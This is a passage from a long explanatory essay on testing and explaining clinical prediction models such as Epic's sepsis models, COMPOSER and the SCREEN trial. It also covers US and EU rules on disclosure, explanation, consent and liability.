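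Such inputs can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that doctors order blood cultures for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the others. A program that flagged everyone with a blood culture order would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85, but it would give doctors no new information. The Duke physician who kept getting calls after ordering blood cultures suspected something similar. Blood cultures also mattered most at Michigan. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only the scores that followed a blood culture order, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. It fell only to 0.61 when they instead excluded those that followed an order for fluids.

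Some of the drop occurs because less is known about patients early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. More than half of the decline in Epic's model may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting early. The method may also slightly understate early performance, because it uses each patient's highest score before treatment, and patients treated soon after arrival have had few scores by then.

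In nearly half of the septic stays, the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis was a lactate test, which a doctor may order without having diagnosed sepsis or decided to treat it. A later alert could still remind the doctor to finish the treatment, as at Duke. But hospitals had adopted Epic's model to find patients whose sepsis doctors had not yet noticed, and it was nearly useless for that purpose at Michigan.

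Results at other hospitals varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the original model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

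### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are much harder to interpret than logistic regression, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

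| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before doctors acted | Positive predictive value | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 35 |

The original model's AUROC in the same systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model is clearly better, and it is nearly as accurate when the researchers count only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. It is also less readable than the original, although the local adjustment and other changes may explain much of the improvement.

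The thresholds also show why a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. The model is also unreliable in the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's septic patients met the definition of sepsis before the model could give them a usable score.

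Most alerts are still false. When the researchers counted every score above the threshold as a separate alert, and an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, staff would have had to handle between 24 and 69 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The test may also have favoured the new model. Staff saw its alerts but not the original model's, and an alert could have prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that made the patient count as septic. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but sepsis rates did not change after the launch, so the effect was probably small. As at Duke, a patient could not count as a case unless a doctor treated them for sepsis.

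A model can also predict the official onset of sepsis but warn later than clinicians would want to start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The new model's median warning came 1.9 hours before that point at Emory and 4.2 hours before it at MetroHealth. The surveyed clinicians had an advantage, since reading a case about sepsis makes a doctor more likely to think of it, and doctors on the wards often acted later than the survey respondents said they would.

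By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organizations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study. The test had found the failure, but many hospitals either hadn't acted on it or had decided the model was good enough for them.

### Tools with reported benefits

Some sepsis tools have better results. At five hospitals, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, the system whose users said they didn't need to understand its logic. When a clinician confirmed an alert, patients were less likely to die, had less organ failure and went home sooner.

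This design compares patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed with those whose alerts they didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, half of 1,000 septic patients might have obvious symptoms and an 8% risk of death, while the other half have confusing symptoms and a 14% risk. If clinicians confirm 80% of the alerts for the first half and 40% for the second, 10% of the patients with confirmed alerts would die, compared with 12.5% of the rest, even if confirming an alert has no effect. Researchers can adjust for such differences, as they did in the study of Medicare's sepsis measures, but only if the records show them.

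The evaluation of COMPOSER, a neural network that UC San Diego Health introduced in December 2022, avoids this problem by comparing periods of time. COMPOSER alerts nurses in two emergency departments, lists the main reasons for the score, and can label a patient as indeterminate if the data look too unfamiliar. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina and colleagues report that 9.5% of septic patients died in the five months after the launch. From the previous two years' records, they forecast that 11.4% (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 13.0) would have died without COMPOSER, a difference of about 22 lives.

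The estimated reduction in deaths depends heavily on the forecast. Before the launch, 10.3% of septic patients died, and that rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points afterwards. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The forecast was reasonable, because the five months ran from December to April and septic patients tend to do worse in winter. But the earlier winters fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, which makes them an awkward basis for predicting a later one, even though the researchers adjusted for Covid-19 infection. The reduction was also significant at only one of the two hospitals.

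Nurses responded to more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor at once, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. Earlier treatment is how one would expect the tool to save lives, but nurses may also have been quicker to call about patients who looked so ill that doctors would have treated them promptly anyway. The hospital had no department without COMPOSER for comparison, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients who triggered alerts but never had sepsis.

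Both tools showed staff some reasons for each alert and came with training or close attention from their developers. Neither study can separate the effect of the prediction from the effects of the explanation, the training or the reminder to think about sepsis.

### A randomized trial of a simple rule

The largest randomized test of a sepsis alert in this record used no machine learning. The SCREEN trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021, tested an alert based on qSOFA. According to *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, qSOFA gives one point each for altered mental state, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less and a breathing rate of 22 or more. Two points within 12 hours triggered the alert, so any nurse could see exactly why it had appeared.

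According to NEJM Journal Watch, 45 wards introduced the alert at different times, in random order, and each ward ran the same alert silently until its turn came. Staff who saw an alert had to acknowledge it and follow a set procedure for assessing the patient. The title of HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) states the main finding, but the figures need explaining.

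Critical Care Reviews reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts, and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) when they couldn't. Those rates are nearly the same, but after statistical adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

This kind of trial needs the adjustment to separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the admission date. Every ward moved from silent to visible alerts, so patients in the visible-alert group were admitted later on average, and the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. Covid-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of them, compared with 5.2% of the silent-alert group. The researchers specified their method in advance, which guards against choosing one that flatters the results, but the estimated benefit still depends on how well the method accounted for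 two very unusual years.

Patients whose alerts staff could see were more likely to receive a lactate test and fluids within 12 hours, and less likely to need vasopressors. But across the wards with visible alerts, the adjusted odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest were 24% higher, those of starting dialysis 20% higher, and those of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often causes illness after antibiotic treatment, 30% higher. Some of these increases may be due to chance. A test of accuracy can't detect this sort of harm, because it arises from what staff do after the alert.

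At Duke, qSOFA predicted sepsis no better than guessing. A hospital that judged it by that result would have rejected a rule that may have reduced deaths in Saudi Arabia. The wards there had a different task, and the procedure that followed the alert may have mattered more than the alert's accuracy. Boussina and colleagues mention a similarly surprising result for Epic's model. In a small randomized project at one centre, patients in the group whose staff used its score spent more days alive and out of hospital.

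SCREEN compared visible alerts with silent ones, so it doesn't show that a readable rule is better than a neural network. It does set a standard that complex models have yet to meet. Boussina and colleagues cite one randomized trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert, which also found fewer deaths but had only 142 patients.

### X-rays from elsewhere and the cost of care

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Networks trained on images from some of the hospitals lost accuracy on X-rays from other hospitals.

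Pooling data from several hospitals doesn't necessarily prevent a network from scoring better than chance without recognising any signs of disease. Suppose a developer combines 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% show pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 1% do. A network that has learned only to recognise which hospital an image came from would have an AUROC of 0.78 on the combined images. Within either hospital, its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as chance. The developer could discover this by reporting results for each hospital separately, or by testing the network at a third hospital.

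*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a fault that external validation would not have exposed, in a commercial program affecting millions of American patients. Health systems used the program's risk scores to choose people with complex needs for extra help, but the scores predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker on average than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

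The program could have predicted costs accurately at every hospital in the country and still had this fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, separately for Black and white patients. An explanation of one patient's score would probably have listed items such as past bills and diagnoses, which are sensible predictors of cost. Someone who asked what the program was predicting might have become suspicious sooner.

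### What found each failure

In the table below, an "outcome audit" means comparing a model's outputs with what happened to patients, using a measure of health that may differ from the one the developers chose.

| Failure | What found it | What else might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first model missed most septic patients | External validation | An outcome audit at any hospital that used it |
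| Much of its apparent accuracy came after doctors had acted | External validation with an earlier cut-off | Reading the list of inputs |
| X-ray networks lost accuracy at other hospitals | External validation | Heat maps, if someone recognised a shortcut |
| The cost program underrated Black patients' needs | Outcome audit | Asking what the program predicted |
| The pneumonia model treated asthma as protective | Reading the model | A trial, at the asthmatics' expense |
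| Duke's calls followed orders for blood cultures | A clinician's observation | Reading the definition of sepsis and the inputs |

Tests found most of these failures, which supports the case for putting testing first. But a routine test would have missed several of them. Kamran and colleagues had to exclude scores from after the first order, and Obermeyer and colleagues had to replace cost with illness as the outcome. A tester who accepted the developers' choice of outcome and timing could have repeated their mistake even with a much larger sample.

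In three of the six cases, a plain statement of what the model predicted and what data it used would have been enough to raise the right question. A developer can publish that information about any black box. But only someone who could see what the model had learned about asthma was likely to object to the asthma rule.

The table can't show how often each method succeeds because it contains only failures that somebody found and published. Researchers with access to thousands of records are more likely to publish than a nurse who notices something odd. Nobody knows how many faults remain in models that no outsider has examined.

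### How many hospitals test their models

The University of Minnesota reports that about 65% of 2,425 American hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. A government survey gives higher figures for 2024. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for health technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 82% assessed accuracy, 74% assessed bias and 79% monitored models after introducing them.

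Testing may well have become more common, but the surveys don't necessarily ask the same questions, and hospitals were reporting on their own testing. A hospital that has checked one of its ten models can say that it evaluates them. ASTP notes that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. The published figures also don't show how thorough the checks were or whether a poor result led anyone to turn a model off.

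Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models from their records supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Wealthier hospitals and members of larger health systems also tested more. Yet 80% of hospitals used models from their records supplier in 2024, and the Epic case shows how much such a model's performance can differ from the supplier's figures.

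The tests of Epic's second version suggest that hospitals can validate more complex models locally, though an editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study warned that this might be impossible. A tester needs the scores and the patients' records but doesn't have to follow the calculation. The greater obstacle for a small hospital is having too few patients. If it treats 50 people with sepsis in a year and the model catches 30 of them, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

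## What regulators require and what patients are owed

A hospital with too few patients to test a model properly has to rely on what the developer discloses and what a regulator has checked. Neither US federal law nor European Union law requires a clinical model to be explainable before it can be used. Both require developers to disclose certain information in some circumstances, but one of the main American requirements is about to end.

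### When American law exempts decision support

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the FDA calls the exempt software "non-device" decision support and regulates the rest as devices. To be exempt, a program must meet all four of these criteria:

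1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

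The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the agency did so without seeking public comment, and that its commissioner presented the change as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. The FDA issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance isn't binding, but developers can use it to see which software the FDA intends to regulate.

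For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs the software needs, its general method, the data it relies on and how it performed in validation. This applies however complex the software is, and even if the company keeps the formula secret. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. A developer could supply nearly all of this for a neural network that nobody can follow, so the FDA is asking for less than the interpretable model the criterion may seem to require.

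One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and they state its purpose, intended users and overall performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because the doctor can't tell which parts of the patient's record it considers, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, which kinds of patients the data covered, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen would also want developers to disclose how they built and tested the model. A list of the most influential variables is closer to a post hoc explanation, and Shapley values might supply it. The FDA sets no standard for how faithful such a list must be.

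The table shows how the FDA treats some of its other examples.

| Software | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment options for kidney failure, matched to guidelines the doctor can read | Exempt | The doctor can review the basis |
| Risk of future heart disease, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA does not plan to enforce the device rules | It gives a single answer, but only one is clinically appropriate |
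| The same program, predicting the next 24 hours | Device | The prediction concerns an immediate danger |
| A program that marks abnormalities on a scan and rates their severity | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| An alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | It gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision |

Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but the developer has to follow the rules for medical devices, which for riskier products include an FDA review before sale. The agency has approved deep-learning software for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, so a black box can pass this review. If software meets the other three criteria, the developer can in effect choose between giving clinicians enough information to judge the advice and having the FDA review the product.

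### Why a readable sepsis alert is still a device

The developer of a sepsis alert doesn't have that choice. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that people over-rely on automated advice more when they have to act quickly. On this reading, hospital software that adds up SIRS points and sounds an alarm is a device, just as a neural network would be, even though any nurse could check the calculation.

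The 2022 guidance also treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, but under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has moved this limit to the fourth criterion without changing its overall approach, and still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. Without that definition, a calculator for the 2HELPS2B seizure score is hard to classify. A specialist has already read the EEG, so the calculator doesn't analyse a signal, and the doctor can follow every step. But it predicts seizures within 72 hours in critically ill patients, some of whom may need treatment quickly.

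The FDA's view of urgent decisions is reasonable, but there is less support for the assumption that clinicians with enough time will use the information to catch mistakes. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment faced no emergency, and heat maps still did little to protect them from a biased model. The guidance also shows only what the FDA thinks the law requires, not whether the sepsis alerts already running in American hospitals have been through a device review.

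### The disclosure rule of 2024

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the standards for certified electronic health records. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments (National Law Review, 2026). In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software.

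In January 2024 ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that revised the certification requirements for decision support (ONC, 2024). It covered software that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition does not depend on how risky the software is or what it is for. A sepsis model that came with a hospital's records system was therefore subject to the rule whether or not the FDA regarded it as a device.

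Developers had until the end of 2024 to make plain-language facts about each tool, called source attributes, available to users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's output, its intended and unsuitable uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers also had to state whether the tool used information such as a patient's demographic details or social circumstances, and to meet requirements for managing the tool's risks.

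Like Duke's "Model Facts" sheet, these disclosures described a model in general but did not explain its individual results. The rule did not require the model to be interpretable or even accurate. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to say to their managers and suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

### Why ONC is removing it

ONC proposed to drop the requirement on 29 December 2025, a year after developers had to start complying. The proposal was part of a larger rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the proposed rule drew more than 6,400 public comments. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria. ONC kept the privacy and security criteria it had planned to remove, but it changed the decision support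 requirements as proposed. From 28 December 2026, developers will no longer have to provide source attributes or meet the risk management requirements for predictive tools.

ONC's main reason was that the disclosures didn't seem to help anyone. According to the National Law Review, developers told the agency that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Developers had complained about the work from the start. Electronic Health Reporter's *The Undue Burden of ONC's HTI-1 on Providers, HIT Developers* argued that companies using decision support from the same supplier would duplicate each other's work, and that hospitals often write their own alerts, which the software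 company doesn't control.

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the criteria as they were. A comment letter on the website of the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2026) recommended keeping them unless the agency offered users another way to get the information, and suggested asking users which facts they found useful. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to do more of the AI vetting themselves.

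ONC accepts that hospitals may now have to pay separately for some functions, but argues that they were probably paying for them already and will see the price more clearly. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the agency also assumes that developers will spend their savings on innovation instead of lowering prices.

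The evidence that clinicians ignored the disclosures comes from the companies that had to produce them, though it is plausible, since few people on a busy ward would stop to read about training data. But bedside use is a poor measure of the disclosures' value, because a committee choosing a sepsis model might read them once, before thousands of patients depend on its choice. A year was also a short time for hospitals to learn to use them. Asking users what they needed, as suggested, would have tested ONC's reason for removing the requirement.

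Developers can still publish the information, and hospitals can require it in their contracts. Large health systems have the staff and bargaining power to do this, but small hospitals, which also have the most trouble testing models, may not. FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws still apply to some tools. ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026.

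### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* describes two ways a medical device can fall into this class. Most do so because the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and the EU's medical device rules require an outside body to assess the device. A few do so because Annex III of the Act lists their type of system, such as software that recognises emotions.

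Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This comes closer than any American rule to requiring explainability, but the meaning of "interpret" is open to dispute. It might be enough for a physician to know that 20% of patients with sepsis scores around 0.64 develop sepsis, or she might need to know why this patient scored 0.64. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and known risks. They must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", which suggests that a system can lack them.

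Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must understand its capacities and limitations, watch for over-reliance, interpret its output correctly and be free to disregard it. A hospital could meet many of these requirements through training, test results and clear lines of authority. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman with failing kidneys, needed the freedom to disregard the alert more than an explanation of it.

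These obligations don't yet apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Industry associations had wanted manufacturers to follow only the medical device rules, and the European Parliament had proposed a change in that direction. The final compromise keeps medical devices under both laws.

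### Who has a right to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it probably doesn't cover most medical devices. The right applies to decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. A device that is high-risk only because of the medical device rules isn't on that list. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which shows the Act as of 27 July 2026, still describes the right as limited to Annex III systems.

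The AI Act's right to an explanation may cover some clinical software, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes draft guidance in which the Commission accepts that such systems may also be medical devices. A patient might have a right to an explanation if software was used to decide how soon he should see a doctor, but not if it only suggested that he had sepsis. It's hard to see a moral reason for this difference, since a missed diagnosis can hurt him as much as a long wait.

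Even where Article 86 applies, the hospital only has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, not how the system computed its output. It might tell a patient that an alert prompted a doctor to examine him, and that she chose antibiotics because of his fever and low blood pressure. A hospital could give this explanation even if the system were a black box, as long as the doctor really had made the decision for those reasons.

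The General Data Protection Regulation may be more demanding. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the credit company had to explain, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the credit company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

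The ruling doesn't clearly favour readable models over black boxes. A company that gave a patient the weights of a logistic regression would fail the court's test, but one that gave a counterfactual explanation of a neural network might pass.

But this right applies only when the decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects. A doctor who weighs a model's score against her own examination makes the decision herself. The boundary is less clear if she nearly always does what the software recommends. In an earlier case about credit scores, decided in 2023, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. A patient could try to apply that reasoning to a hospital where staff follow every alert.

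### Informed consent

Many people believe patients are owed more than the law now gives them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch (2021) expect that doctors will be obliged to follow models once the models outperform human experts. But they argue that shared decision-making also requires doctors to give patients the information they need to choose treatment in the light of their own values. If nobody can explain why a black box recommends an operation, the doctor can't pass on the reasons, and the patient can't properly take part in the decision.

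The strength of this argument depends on what patients need to know. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not warned her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. The mother needed to know how large the risk was and that she could have a caesarean, but not how researchers had calculated the figure.

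A model's estimates can serve the same purpose. Suppose a black box predicts that a cancer patient has a 60% chance of surviving five years with one drug, which often damages the nerves in the hands, and a 55% chance with another that doesn't. If the estimates are reliable, a pianist might reasonably choose the second drug without knowing how the model works. She can't make that choice if the software displays only the name of the first drug. The developer could fix this by showing the expected outcomes of each option, without making the model interpretable.

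Bjerring and Busch have a stronger case when the patient has reason to doubt that the estimate applies to her. If a model rates a woman as high risk but she feels well and her scan looks normal, she may hesitate to have a biopsy. Her doctor can tell her that 30 in 100 women with that score have cancer, but may have no answer if she asks whether something unusual about her own scan misled the model. A reliable explanation would help them both, but an unreliable one could make her choice less informed by persuading her to consent for a false reason.

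### The right to contest a diagnosis

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue for a different right, the patient's right to contest a diagnosis that involves AI. To do so effectively, they argue, a patient needs to know about the data the system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and how work is divided between the system and the health professionals.

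A hospital could provide all of this without tracing how the model reached a particular result. Suppose a patient learns that a model uses seizure history as an input and that her record wrongly lists a seizure. She can have the record corrected and ask the hospital to run the model again. If the predicted risk falls sharply, she has shown that the error mattered, even if the model is a black box. If she learns that the developers tested the model on very few people her age, she has a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

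This approach is less useful to a patient whose data are correct and whose group is well tested, but who still thinks the result is wrong. She can ask another doctor to examine her, but she can't point to a mistake in the model's reasoning. The same is often true when she contests a doctor's intuition, although she can question the doctor. The right also helps little if nobody has the time or authority to reconsider the diagnosis, or if the patient never learns that a model was involved.

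### Who answers for harm

A third reason for demanding explanations is that somebody has to answer for mistakes. It seems unfair to blame a doctor for following advice she had no way to judge. Before studying Sepsis Watch, Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A nurse who had to obey an alert, or a physician with no time to check it, could easily end up in this position.

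In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen explain that American courts generally judge doctors by the standard of care, which is what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor who follows a model's advice to give an unusual treatment risks liability if it harms the patient. If she ignores the advice and gives the usual treatment, she is fairly safe from liability, even if the model was right. The law therefore encourages doctors to use models mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, so patients gain little from a model that is better than their doctor.

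A model's explanation might help a doctor justify an unusual treatment, but it could also increase her share of the blame. A lawyer could show a jury a heat map that highlighted bones instead of lungs and ask why she didn't notice. Experiments suggest most clinicians wouldn't have noticed either. If explanations don't make doctors much better at catching errors, they may move responsibility from the company that made the model to the doctor without giving her more control.

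Courts can also deal with opacity by changing who has to prove what. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume one or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but selling an opaque model becomes a legal risk for it.

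### Evidence of benefit instead of an explanation

Blackman and Veerapen's 2025 review in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making* examines practical, ethical and legal arguments for requiring explanations. In reply to the practical argument, they say that doctors can treat a model's output like a clinical guideline. This comparison also bears on consent and liability. A doctor who recommends a treatment because of a guideline tells the patient its likely benefits and its risks. She seldom describes how the committee reached its recommendation, and she may not know. She is still responsible for deciding whether the treatment suits the patient.

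On this view, patients are owed good evidence that using the model helps people like them, and an explanation of how the model computes its output can't replace that evidence. A patient with sepsis would presumably prefer an unexplained alert that improved his chance of survival to a well-explained one that made no difference. London's argument about medicine also supports this view.

Evidence about groups doesn't answer every question a patient might reasonably ask. He may want to know why his doctor stopped one drug and started another, and the software's good record doesn't explain that. His question is about the doctor's decision, so she can answer by describing his symptoms, the test results, the alternatives and the part the model played. Sendak and colleagues at Duke also distinguished between explaining a decision and explaining the model. If the model's output is the only reason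 for the decision, though, the doctor can't explain one without the other. She should at least tell the patient so, and tell him how often the model is wrong.

Showing that a model benefits patients is harder than showing that it is highly accurate on past records, and few sepsis models have been tested in a randomized trial. People who think patients are owed evidence instead of explanations therefore have as much reason as anyone to object when developers no longer have to disclose how they tested their models. Even HTI-1 required disclosure only to the software's users, so a patient who wanted the test results depended on hospital staff having read them.
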